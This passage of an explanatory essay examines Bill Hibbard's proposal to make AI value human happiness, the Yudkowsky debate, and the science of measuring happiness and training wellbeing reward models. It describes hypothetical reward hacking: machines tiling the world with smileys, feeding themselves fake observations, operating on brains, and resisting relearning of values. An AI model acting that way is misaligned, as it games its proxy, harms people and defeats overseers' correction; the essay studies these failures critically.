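# Teaching machines a robust concept of human happiness, and whether happiness is the right target

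## The proposal to train machines on human happiness

One way to give an artificial intelligence a goal is to have it learn the goal from how people react. Bill Hibbard proposed an early version of this idea in 2001. Machines would first learn to tell happy people from unhappy people, and more capable machines would then take human happiness as their own basic motive. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. Developers now train language models in much the same two steps, using people's ratings of answers instead of the faces and voices Hibbard proposed.

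Hibbard worked on scientific visualization at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he was the principal author of Vis5D, a program for animating weather simulations (Lifeboat Foundation, *Dr. Bill Hibbard*). He set out the plan in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column for the periodical *Computer Graphics*, where he predicted intelligent machines within about a century and far more intelligent ones shortly afterwards. He thought Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, were a poor safeguard because laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Animals learn from values, such as eating and avoiding pain, which are more basic than laws and reinforce some behaviours while discouraging others. Hibbard wanted designers to choose those values for machines, so that a machine's innate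 emotion would be "unconditional love for all humans".

Hibbard proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into a more complex machine, which would receive positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are unhappy. The column also includes refinements that the later dispute mostly overlooked. The machine would learn to predict future happiness, health and wealth, and treat those predictions as values too. Hibbard warned against reducing everything to one number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed. The machine would have no values in its own interest.

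In machine learning, a *reward* is a number that a system receives after it acts, and training makes actions followed by high rewards more frequent. In Hibbard's plan, the reward is high when people are happy. No instrument measures happiness directly, so another system has to compute the reward from images and sound. A *reward model* learns from human judgements or reactions to score situations, and its scores serve as the reward in training a second system. Hibbard's happiness recognizer is a reward model, though he did not use the term.

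A *utility function* is more general than a reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) defines it over histories. A history $h = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t)$ lists the actions $a_i$ a system has taken and the observations $o_i$ it has received, and the utility function $u$ gives every possible history a number between 0 and 1. The system predicts the histories each available action may lead to, weights their utilities by probability, discounts the later ones, and takes the action with the highest total. In the simplest case the utility is just the latest reward, $u(h) = r_t$, and the system chooses actions that it predicts will make the recognizer's output high. A designer can also define $u$ by the condition of the people themselves, as far as the machine can infer it. Much of Hibbard's later work depends on the difference between these two definitions.

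The recognizer works from expressions, which are only a *proxy* for happiness, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. Smiles are a fair proxy among people who have no reason to fake them. But Hibbard's recognizer would learn from ordinary people in ordinary settings, and the second machine would then apply it in a world it could rearrange. This could create a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model learned from and those in which it is later used.

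### The exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the plan would destroy the world if anyone managed to carry it out. He and Hibbard argued about it for years on public mailing lists. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes an early exchange in which Yudkowsky pointed out that a drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy a test based on faces, voices and body language, as would quintillions of tiny mannequins. The machine would appear to work for as long as it lacked the power to replace people.

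Hibbard answered that this describes a stimulus-response loop and has nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent machine would form a model of the world in which human happiness goes with a loving family, food and shelter, freedom, a meaningful vocation and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He had already written, in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, that such machines would simulate human social life in detail to cope with the "ambiguities of human happiness". He noted that a baby starts with a simple liking for warmth and milk and ends up with a rich set of values about its mother. He loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

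That reply assumes that a machine would come to value people as well as their smiles, just as Hibbard cared about his wife as well as about the sound. He gave no mechanism by which this would happen. A machine can learn that family life makes people smile and still score its plans by the smiles. It would then use its knowledge of families only until it found an easier way to produce smiles.

The better-known exchange began in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI and global risk. He quoted the 2001 plan and asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than a human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. Yudkowsky (2006), under the same subject line, thought greater accuracy would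 not solve the problem. A superintelligence can easily tell a smiley from a person, but a finite set of examples leaves open which of them its learned values count as a good case. Timing makes the problem worse. While the machine is weak, it cannot fill the galaxy with smileys, so no trainer marks one as wrong. By the time it can, the trainers' frowns are a few negative cases against an enormous number of positive ones.

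Hibbard has turned out to be right about recognition itself, since today's vision systems can easily tell a drawn smiley from a person. But Yudkowsky had already granted that machines could learn to make this distinction.

Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky was attacking an idea he had since replaced. In a 2004 paper, which he quoted in the same email, he had split the learning into two layers. The first learns to recognize humans and their happiness, and is reinforced by agreement from the humans it currently recognizes. The second learns how to act, and is reinforced by human happiness as the first layer currently defines it. This lets the definition of happiness be corrected as the world changes, whereas the 2001 version fixed it before the powerful machine went to work.

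Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between training on agreement and training on smiles, since a machine can counterfeit both. He imagined molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" in place of molecular smileys. Yudkowsky (2008) added in *Magical Categories* that the machine might mass-produce things that, by its own concepts, resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make. The proposal is also circular, because the machine learns who is human from the agreement of those it already classes as human, and so can reinforce its own mistakes about who counts.

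In an email of 15 June, Hibbard (2006) accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize as accurately as any human". He repudiated hard-wired recognition, though he wasn't sure that it must fail, and said he would intervene if somebody tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper. But he still argued that people agree broadly about classifications, and almost unanimously that a molecular smiley is not a human, so a machine reinforced for agreeing with people will learn what they agree on. He may well be right about cases that people have already met and discussed, but Yudkowsky was worried about cases that nobody has met, where there is not yet a consensus to learn from.

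### What Hibbard changed afterwards

The first of the later revisions deals with machines that deceive themselves. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets a system rewrite its own observations, and they argued that a reward-seeking system would use it. A machine on the 2001 plan could hold a film of laughing children in front of its own camera. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard has the system infer a model of the world from its whole history and then compute utility from that model. He illustrated the idea with his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen and cared how they were doing, and watching a film on television would not change his view of their situation.

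Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example in which a system has a reason to keep observing its environment. The system scores 1 each time it correctly predicts a true-or-false variable and 0 otherwise. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. A system that keeps observing is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average score of 0.875. A system that feeds itself invented observations loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. Hibbard acknowledged that he had shown this incentive by examples and had no proof for a broad class of systems.

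An accurate model of people's happiness helps little if the machine can change the people. In the 2014 book, Hibbard quoted his own sentence from 2001 and conceded that it "may cause AI agents to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness." An illustration shows a machine that earns reward by helping a man, then operates on his brain so that it gets the reward whether or not it helps him. The book's title page lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by then the new name of Yudkowsky's institute, among Hibbard's affiliations.

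His new design starts with a system that only observes and takes no actions of its own. It learns a model of the world detailed enough to include individual people. A second system then asks these modelled people to rate possible futures between 0 and 1. In simplified notation, let $r_d(s, F)$ be the rating that person $d$, as he or she is at time $s$, gives to his or her own life in future $F$. The obvious choice is $r_d(\text{future}, F)$, where the person who will live that life does the rating. But the machine can push this rating up by altering the person. Hibbard therefore uses $r_d(\text{now}, F)$, the verdict of people as they are today, and scores a future by

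$$U(F) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} f\big(r_d(\text{now}, F)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the set of people alive when the machine makes its choice, which removes any gain from creating new people who are easy to please. $f$ rises more slowly at higher ratings, so improving a low rating counts for more than improving a high one. People who die stay in the average at zero, so the machine gains nothing by killing unhappy people. Hibbard had listed similar conditions in the 2006 correspondence, where Yudkowsky compared them to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

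The formula blocks the brain surgery if the models of people are good, but it has other weak points, several of which Hibbard saw. The modelled people visit a future briefly rather than live in it. Hibbard thought it reasonable that, taken together, they would give catastrophes low ratings. A bad future that looks good on a short visit is harder for them to recognize, and the machine is searching for futures that rate well. Human values also change, and Hibbard did not want a world run on the prejudices of past centuries, so he had the machine relearn people's values at intervals. But a machine that maximizes its current score may have a reason to prevent that update. Hibbard devoted much of another chapter to this conflict.

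Hibbard changed both the target and the method. His 2014 machine pursues what people would judge to be a good future, and they can judge it by their health and freedom as well as their happiness. In the preface, he hoped that humanity would use such machines for scientific discovery "rather than to pursue a hedonistic dead end".

### Two questions and three meanings of happiness

In a 2022 online discussion, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, split the dispute into two questions. The first is whether Hibbard's method would learn a stable, robust concept of human happiness, fit to serve as the reward or utility function of a very capable machine. The second is whether, if it did, happiness is what we want. A robust concept here is a learned concept that still sorts cases the way its trainers meant in new situations, even when a system searches for the highest score.

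The molecular smileys example is about whether the method works. Euphoride is harder to classify, because people on the drug might feel as happy as they look. If they do, the recognizer is correct, and anyone who still objects to the drug is objecting to happiness as the target.

Cannell did not expect the plan to work as Hibbard wrote it in 2001, but he found Yudkowsky's criticism overconfident. He thought that deep learning, the training of large neural networks behind most current AI, might produce a reasonable proxy for what people want. He said that whether happiness is the right target depends largely on how it is defined, and that it is probably enough if it includes satisfaction, by which he meant empowerment, curiosity, self-actualization and the like, "the basis of fun". He considered happiness alone the wrong goal and leaned towards empowerment, roughly a person's range of future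 options, as a better one.

The answer depends on what "happiness" means, and people use the word in at least three ways. It can mean how good or bad a person feels at a given moment, which psychologists call affect. *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for a "moment-based approach" of this kind. Happiness can also mean life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. Survey researchers often treat happiness and satisfaction together. *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* gives as typical examples a question asking whether people are "very happy, pretty happy, or not too happy" and another asking how satisfied they are, all things considered. Philosophers sometimes use "happiness" to mean wellbeing, a life that goes well for the person living it, whatever makes it go well.

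A man whose business partner is secretly stealing from him might be cheerful and tell a survey that he is very satisfied with his life. Many people would say that his life is going worse than he thinks. A hedonist, who holds that wellbeing consists only of pleasure and the absence of suffering, would say that the theft doesn't harm him until it makes him feel worse.

Hibbard used the word in all of these ways. His 2001 recognizer reads momentary feeling from the face and voice. By June 2006 he expected the machine to learn to classify "long term life satisfaction", and his 2003 list of family, freedom, vocation and friends reads like an account of a good life. Each of these targets is more attractive than the one before but harder to detect with a camera. Cannell's "satisfaction" is broader than the survey researchers' term, under which a person can be quite satisfied with a life that holds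 little curiosity and few options.

The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that studies wellbeing, argues that life satisfaction scores can be a useful indicator of wellbeing even if wellbeing does not consist in life satisfaction. But Hibbard's recognizer would have to meet a higher standard than an indicator used to compare policies, because a powerful machine would be trying to raise the recognizer's output.

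## What smiles, ratings and surveys measure

Hibbard's recognizer would have to learn from some record of how people feel. A camera can record how a face moves. People can also rate their feelings when a phone prompts them, describe yesterday from memory, or judge their lives as a whole in a survey. Psychologists and economists have compared these measures for decades, and each differs from what people feel in its own way.

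### Faces

How well a smile indicates happiness depends on how often people smile when they are happy (*reliability*) and how rarely they smile when they are not (*specificity*). *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on both measures for happiness and five other emotions. It concluded that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that facial expressions are not reliable or specific enough to justify inferring what a person feels. In one meta-analysis it cites, covering 76 studies and 4,487 participants, the expression expected for an emotion appeared on average in 22% of emotional episodes.

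The psychologists Durán and Fernández-Dols carried out that analysis in 2018. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), they reported an average co-occurrence of emotion and expression of 0.13 when they counted only complete expressions, and 0.23 when they included partial ones. The correlation between the strength of the feeling and that of the expression averaged 0.30, so differences in one account for about 9% of the variation in the other.

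Those averages cover all six emotions, and smiling tracks amusement much more closely than they suggest. *Coherence between emotion and facial expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) reports that in studies that followed the same person through many jokes, cartoons or film scenes, the correlation between how amused people felt and how much they smiled ranged from 0.56 to 0.73. For other positive feelings, such as the pleasure of looking at a pleasant picture or imagining a happy scene, comparable correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.36. Even amusement often doesn't show on the face. Single jokes made 57% of participants smile, but only 23% gave a Duchenne smile, which also raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and which many people take as the mark of real happiness. When an experimenter clowned around, however, every participant gave a Duchenne smile.

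*Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, a reply to Durán and Fernández-Dols, disputes the pessimistic reading. It points out that their average effect is larger than 76% of the effects that earlier meta-analyses found across personality and social psychology. It also argues that the effect would have been larger still if they had counted amusement as happiness and included studies that follow one person over time. Even if all of this is right, an effect that is large by the standards of social psychology can be too small for judging one person's happiness from a single smile. A weak link between smiles and happiness could be enough for a machine that averaged over millions of faces, provided that the errors were random.

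Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile, and interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did. People also smile when they are unhappy. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* cites an experiment in which people smiled during both a frustrating task and a delightful one. Most studies don't report how often an expression appears without its emotion, so the specificity of expressions remains largely unknown.

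To see why specificity matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that people smile in 50% of their happy moments and 20% of their other moments, and are happy half the time. Then 71% of smiles come from happy moments. Shop staff smile at customers however they feel, so for them the 20% might rise to 50%, and a smile would then carry no information about happiness. A recognizer trained on friends at a party would misjudge how happy the staff are, even if it detected every smile.

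Better computer vision helps detect smiles. In a 2017 contest, 38 programs trained on a million images identified facial muscle movements in less controlled photographs with an accuracy below 83%, and vision systems have improved since then. Modern systems also aren't limited to the textbook smile. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used neural networks on 45,231 videos of people's reactions and found 12 dimensions of expression that distinguish different emotional experiences. But a network can learn what an expression means only if its training data include what the person felt. Researchers mostly have to ask people this, because Barrett and colleagues found no measurement of the body or brain that consistently identifies one emotion and no other.

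### Reports from the moment and from memory

The most direct way to ask about happiness is *experience sampling*. A phone prompts people at random times of day to say how they feel at that moment. They don't have to remember anything, and the random timing gives a fair sample of ordinary life, except when people are asleep or too busy to answer.

The *day reconstruction method* interrupts people less. Participants divide the previous day into episodes, rather like scenes in a film, note what they were doing and with whom, and rate their feelings in each one. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004), in *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience*, tried it on 909 employed women in Texas. If episode $i$ lasted $t_i$ minutes and received a rating of $a_i$, the average feeling over the day is

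$$\bar a = \frac{\sum_i t_i a_i}{\sum_i t_i}.$$

An hour of boredom therefore counts six times as much as ten minutes of it, but people do not weigh time this way when they look back on an experience and give it a single rating.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) showed this with cold water in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. Thirty-two men each went through two trials. In the short one, they held one hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long one, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenters slowly warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. Although the long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more, 22 of the 32 men chose the long one when asked which they would repeat.

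Kahneman's explanation is the *peak-end rule*. People judge a past experience roughly by averaging its most intense moment and its last moment. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 throughout the first minute and falls steadily to 6 by the end of the long trial. Adding up the pain second by second gives 480 for the short trial and 690 for the long one. The peak-end rule gives 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so people remember the long trial as less painful. The length of an experience has little effect on how people remember it, which psychologists call *duration neglect*. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, found the same thing in colonoscopy patients, who reported their pain every minute. Some procedures took four minutes and others over an hour, but patients did not remember the long ones as much worse.

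A rating given afterwards therefore measures how a person remembers an experience. Memories matter too, since people live with them and use them to decide what to do next. But a person who wants less total pain would be wrong to choose the long trial, and a machine trained on the men's choices would learn to offer it.

### Feeling happy and being satisfied

Many surveys about life as a whole ask people to place themselves on a ladder with steps numbered from 0, for the worst possible life, to 10, for the best. People can choose a high step even in a week when they feel miserable, because the question is about their whole life.

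The best-known evidence that life evaluations and daily feelings diverge concerns income. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High Income Improves Evaluation of Life but Not Emotional Well-Being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily survey of Americans. Each doubling of income was associated with about the same gain in ladder scores, throughout the income range. Feelings on the previous day, such as enjoyment, worry and sadness, improved with income only up to about $75,000 a year.

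Later research has mostly overturned the famous plateau. *Experienced Well-Being Rises with Income, Even Above $75,000 per Year* (Killingsworth, 2021) used experience sampling with 33,391 employed American adults, who gave over 1.7 million reports on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Their feelings kept improving with the logarithm of income well beyond $75,000. Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found a plateau only among the least happy 20% or so of people, whose unhappiness eased as income rose to about $100,000 but not beyond that. For everyone else, happiness kept rising with income, and among the happiest people it rose faster at high incomes.

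They traced the earlier result to the questions. The 2010 survey took yes-or-no answers about yesterday's feelings, and most people said yes to enjoyment and happiness. Once someone has said yes, the survey can't register any further improvement. So the questions could distinguish degrees of misery but not degrees of happiness. (These are all comparisons between richer and poorer people, so they do not establish how much a raise would change anybody's feelings.)

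Income is thus weaker evidence of a split between feeling and satisfaction than it was in 2010, but the split still appears elsewhere in the same data. Kahneman and Deaton found that income and education are more closely associated with the ladder, while health, loneliness and caring for a relative are more closely associated with daily feelings. A machine that raised ladder scores would therefore put its effort into different things from one that raised the average feeling of a day.

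### What the numbers on a scale mean

The trouble with the yes-or-no questions is an extreme case of a problem that affects every happiness scale. Answers come in an order, but the order does not fix the distances between them. Suppose a survey offers the answers 1 (not too happy), 2 (pretty happy) and 3 (very happy). Everybody in group A answers 2. Half of group B answer 1 and the other half answer 3. Which group is happier on average depends on how much happiness each answer stands for:

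| Happiness assigned to answers 1, 2 and 3 | Average of group A | Average of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 4 | 3 |

All three scorings respect the order of the answers, and nothing in the answers themselves favours one scoring over another.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argued that this problem affects the whole field. Ranking two groups on a three-point scale without further assumptions requires three conditions. Nobody in the happier group may choose the bottom answer, nobody in the other group may choose the top one, and the share of the happier group at the top must be at least as large as the share of the other group in the middle. The last condition is needed because each answer covers a range of feelings, and the happier group's middle answers might all come from the bottom of that range. Real surveys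 almost never satisfy these conditions. In an appendix circulated a year earlier, Bond and Lang (2018) checked nine well-known results, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and none passed.

Economists usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, within each group. Suppose group A has the higher mean, $\mu_A > \mu_B$, but group B has the larger variance, $\sigma_B^2 > \sigma_A^2$. Now stretch the upper end of the scale by replacing each level of happiness $h$ with $e^{ch}$, where a larger $c$ means more stretching. This keeps everyone in the same order, and the mean of a group becomes

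$$\exp\left(c\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2\right).$$

As $c$ grows, the variance counts for more, and group B overtakes group A once $c$ exceeds $2(\mu_A - \mu_B)/(\sigma_B^2 - \sigma_A^2)$. If group A has the larger variance as well as the higher mean, stretching the lower end of the scale reverses the order instead. The ranking stays the same under both kinds of stretching only if the variances are exactly equal.

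The appendix applies this to the Easterlin paradox, the economist Richard Easterlin's observation that Americans have not become happier on average as the country has grown richer. Under the normal assumption, average happiness fell slightly as national income rose, but the spread of happiness also shrank. Stretching the lower end of the scale makes that shrinkage count for more, because it leaves fewer people far down the scale. The negative relation disappears at $c$ of about 0.68 and turns positive with more stretching, but the positive relation is not statistically significant at the 5% level until $c$ reaches 2.25. Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups use the answers in the same way, and they rejected that assumption for every survey with enough answer categories to test it.

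Defenders of happiness scales reply that most of these ways of stretching the scale are far-fetched. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, describe several ways to narrow them down. One is to compare medians, because stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle, though a machine that maximized the median could ignore everyone well below it. Another is to use response times, because people answer faster when their feelings are far from the border between two answers, so their speed indicates where they lie within a category. Satisfaction with a job, a home or one's health also has a nearly straight-line relationship with later decisions to quit, which would be odd if a step near the bottom of the scale meant something very different from a step near the top.

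Kaiser and Lepinteur then asked people directly, in a survey of April 2026 that they added to a revised version of the paper. They had 1,127 American and British respondents rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then position a slider for each answer, so that the gaps between the sliders showed how far apart they had taken the answers to be. The sliders started in random places to avoid suggesting equal gaps. To summarize the result, Kaiser and Lepinteur divide the standard deviation of the gaps by the largest value it could take:

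$$C = \frac{\mathrm{SD}(\text{gaps})}{\max \mathrm{SD}(\text{gaps})}.$$

A scale with equal gaps scores 0, and one where a single gap covers the whole range scores 1. The average respondent scored about 0.17, and very few scored above 0.5. Around 36% said they had meant the gaps to be equal. Other methods gave broadly similar values. In one, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in centimetres or feet, so the ratings could be compared directly with the heights.

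The uneven scorings in the table above, 1, 2, 5 and 1, 4, 5, both have a $C$ of 0.5, which is rare among real respondents. But groups A and B tie when the gaps are equal, so even slightly unequal gaps put one of them ahead. Larger differences between groups take more uneven gaps to reverse. If 60% of group B answer 3 and 40% answer 1, B is ahead when the gaps are equal, and A overtakes it only if the middle answer lies more than 60% of the way up from the bottom, which requires a $C$ above 0.2. If 75% of group B answer 3, reversing the order requires a $C$ above 0.5.

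The same pattern holds for published research. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the estimates could change sign under some rescaling of the survey answers, as Bond and Lang would expect, but only about 25% could do so under a rescaling no more uneven than the average respondent's use of the scale. Of the statistically significant estimates (at the 5% level) that the papers discussed, hardly any changed sign under such a rescaling.

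That is a good answer to the claim that happiness surveys can't establish anything, but it works less well for comparisons of size. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that even modest unevenness greatly changes the estimate of how much income would make up for losing a job. A researcher who only wants to know whether unemployment makes people less satisfied can ignore this, but it matters for a machine with a limited budget, which has to decide how much of one good to give up for another. The sliders also don't address whether one person's 6 means the same as another's, a separate problem that Kaiser and Lepinteur set aside.

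### What a learner inherits from each signal

Some of these errors would shrink if a machine had enough data. Let $Y$ be the signal it learns from, such as a smile or a survey answer, and let $x$ be everything it observes about a person and the situation. In simplified form,

$$Y = r(H) + b(x) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $H$ is how the person feels, $r$ is the way people turn feelings into expressions or answers, $b(x)$ is a bias that depends on the situation, and $\varepsilon$ is random error, such as a slip of the finger. As its data grow, a learner that minimizes squared error approaches the average of $Y$ in situations like $x$. The random error averages out to zero, but the bias and the peculiarities of $r$ remain because they are part of that average.

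Smiles are a biased measure of happiness partly because company affects how much people smile. A machine rewarded for smiles could earn more reward by putting judo winners in front of a crowd, whether or not they enjoyed it. It could learn to discount the crowd's effect if its trainers labelled each face with the person's own report of their feelings, but it would then learn the errors in those reports. If onlookers supplied the labels, it would learn what onlookers think happy people look like. Barrett and colleagues note that people who pose an emotion match the textbook expression better than people who feel it.

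A machine trained on ratings made after an event would learn to add a mild ending to a painful experience, even if that meant more pain in total. Reports made in the moment avoid this problem and come closest to measuring affect. But they miss anything that doesn't change how the person feels at the time, such as a business partner's undiscovered theft. Life evaluations miss that too.

Some theories of wellbeing hold that satisfaction itself is what is good for people, but life evaluations still have the problem of spacing. The answers put levels of satisfaction in order without showing how far apart they are. A machine might have to choose between a policy that leaves everyone fairly satisfied and one that makes half of them miserable and half delighted. This is the same choice as the one between groups A and B, and more answers to the same question would not settle it, however many were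 collected.

Collecting all the signals would reveal where they conflict. In the cold-water experiment, adding up the pain second by second favours the short trial, while the men's later choices favour the long one. Repeating the experiment with more men would measure the disagreement more precisely, but somebody would still have to decide which measure the machine should follow.

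## How a model is trained to predict wellbeing, and how well it does

A model that predicts wellbeing usually learns from comparisons. Researchers collect pairs of situations, ask people which is more pleasant, and use the answers to fit a model that gives each situation a score. This way, people don't have to rate situations on a numerical scale. The researchers then test the scores on pairs the model has not seen.

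### From comparisons to a score

Let $U(S)$ be the score the model gives to situation $S$. The model's prediction for a pair depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(S \text{ preferred to } T) = \sigma\big(U(S) - U(T)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. If a walk in the park scores 1.2 and a walk across a car park scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the park.

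Training changes the model so that the verdicts people gave become more probable. If people preferred $S$, the model incurs the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(U(S) - U(T)\big),$$

which is small when the model gave that verdict a high probability. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if people preferred the park and 1.31 if they preferred the car park. Each training step pushes the two scores in the direction of the verdict, with a force equal to the probability that the model gave to the other answer. The push is 0.27 if people chose the park, as the model expected, and 0.73 if they chose the car park. Over thousands of pairs, the scores settle where these pushes roughly cancel. Developers of chatbots commonly use the same loss to train reward models on people's choices between two answers.

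Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, so a score of zero has no special meaning. If the training data contain every vote and 73% of people prefer $S$, the best fit is a difference of 1 between the scores. A large difference therefore means that people agree, but $S$ may be only slightly more pleasant. For example, nearly everyone would rather win 101 dollars than 100, but the extra dollar hardly makes them happier. Comparisons avoid the problem of people using rating scales differently, but they don't measure how much more pleasant one option is than another.

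### Scoring written scenarios

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples for testing what language models know about morality. Its utilitarianism section, named after the theory that we should bring about as much wellbeing as possible, contains about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. Paid online workers wrote the scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, from the viewpoint of a typical American. One pair compares biting into an apple that looked sweet but is sour with biting into a laundry detergent capsule that looked sweet. Another compares learning on your birthday that you have cancer with learning it on your wedding day. Seven other workers then ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers kept a set of scenarios only if a majority agreed with every comparison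 in it.

The workers imagined these events and mostly had not lived through them, so the labels record what people expect to be pleasant, including any mistaken expectations they share.

The team took several language models already trained on large amounts of text and *fine-tuned* them, or trained them further, on about 14,000 of the pairs. They tested the models on two other sets. To make the harder set, they trained two small models on most of the candidate pairs and tested them on the rest. They repeated this with different splits and kept the pairs on which the small models did worst.

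| Model | Accuracy on the ordinary test | Accuracy on the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Average of word meanings, ignoring word order | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| BERT-large | 74.6% | 49.1% |
| GPT-3, given a few examples and no fine-tuning | 73.7% | 64.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9% | 67.4% |

BERT-large does no better than guessing on the hard test, but this score understates its ability. One of the two small models used to filter the pairs was a compressed version of BERT, so the filter selected pairs that BERT-like models tend to get wrong. Still, a method that ignores word order gets more than two thirds of the pairs in the ordinary test right, so a good part of that test must be solvable from pleasant and unpleasant words alone.

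Some of RoBERTa-large's individual scores are stranger than one would expect from its accuracy. It gave 0.2 to a cup that is half full and −1.7 to one that is half empty. It gave 15.2 to winning 100,000 dollars and 11.5 to winning 101,101 dollars, which the formula converts to 98% confidence that people prefer the smaller prize. Saving 100,000 lives scored 9.337 and saving a million scored 9.338. The death of everyone on Earth scored higher than being in a severe car accident. A model can rank apples and detergent correctly and still make errors like these, and a system that searches for high scores is more likely to encounter them than a test made of everyday pairs.

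Such scores are also easy to over-interpret, because the raters ranked scenarios by how pleasant they were for the person in them. AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, a textbook chapter, presents this model as an example of a wellbeing function and applies it to the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever makes a train hit one person instead of three. Pulling the lever scored −4.6 and leaving it alone scored −7.9, from which the chapter concludes that pulling it increases wellbeing. But the model was not trained to add up the interests of the people on the track. The person in this scenario is the one holding the lever, and the scores may only reflect how terrible that person would feel.

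### Scoring videos

Hibbard wanted his machine to learn from what it could see. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) came closer to this with a dataset of 26,670 silent video clips, each about 14 seconds long. Workers watched pairs of clips and chose the more pleasant one. Hibbard's recognizer would have learned what pleased people look like. This model isn't shown the viewer's face and has to predict the viewer's feelings from what happens on the screen, so it learns which situations please people.

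The researchers used the same loss for the videos as for the written scenarios. Their best model chose the right clip in 86.7% of test pairs. It had first been trained on Kinetics, a separate collection of videos labelled with human actions, and without that training the same model reached only 63.4%. The best model put 44.6% of lists of three or four clips in the right order, where guessing would give about 17%. If its errors were independent, a model that is right on 86.7% of pairs would correctly order about 75% of three-clip lists and 65% of four-clip lists. The comparisons in the lists must therefore be harder than the typical pair, or the errors must cluster.

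Mazeika and colleagues also tested how well viewers' reports of 27 emotions for the same clips predict which clip in a pair people find more pleasant. Predictions from joy alone were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while predictions from all 27 emotions were right 89.6% of the time. Joy may have predicted so poorly partly because the researchers avoided pairs with obvious contrasts, such as a joyful clip and a frightening one. But two clips can also contain equally little joy when one is dull and the other disgusting. A recognizer that detected only joy could not tell them apart, even if it detected joy perfectly.

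Nine workers judged each pair, and the researchers kept it only if at least eight agreed. They did this to get reliable labels, but it means that the 86.7% accuracy applies only to clear cases. The test excluded closer pairs, such as those that split the workers five to four, so the accuracy doesn't measure how well the model would handle them.

### How much the labels add

The video model gained more than 20 percentage points from earlier training unrelated to pleasantness. Language models benefit similarly from *pretraining*, the initial training on large amounts of text. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the ETHICS task pretraining already covers.

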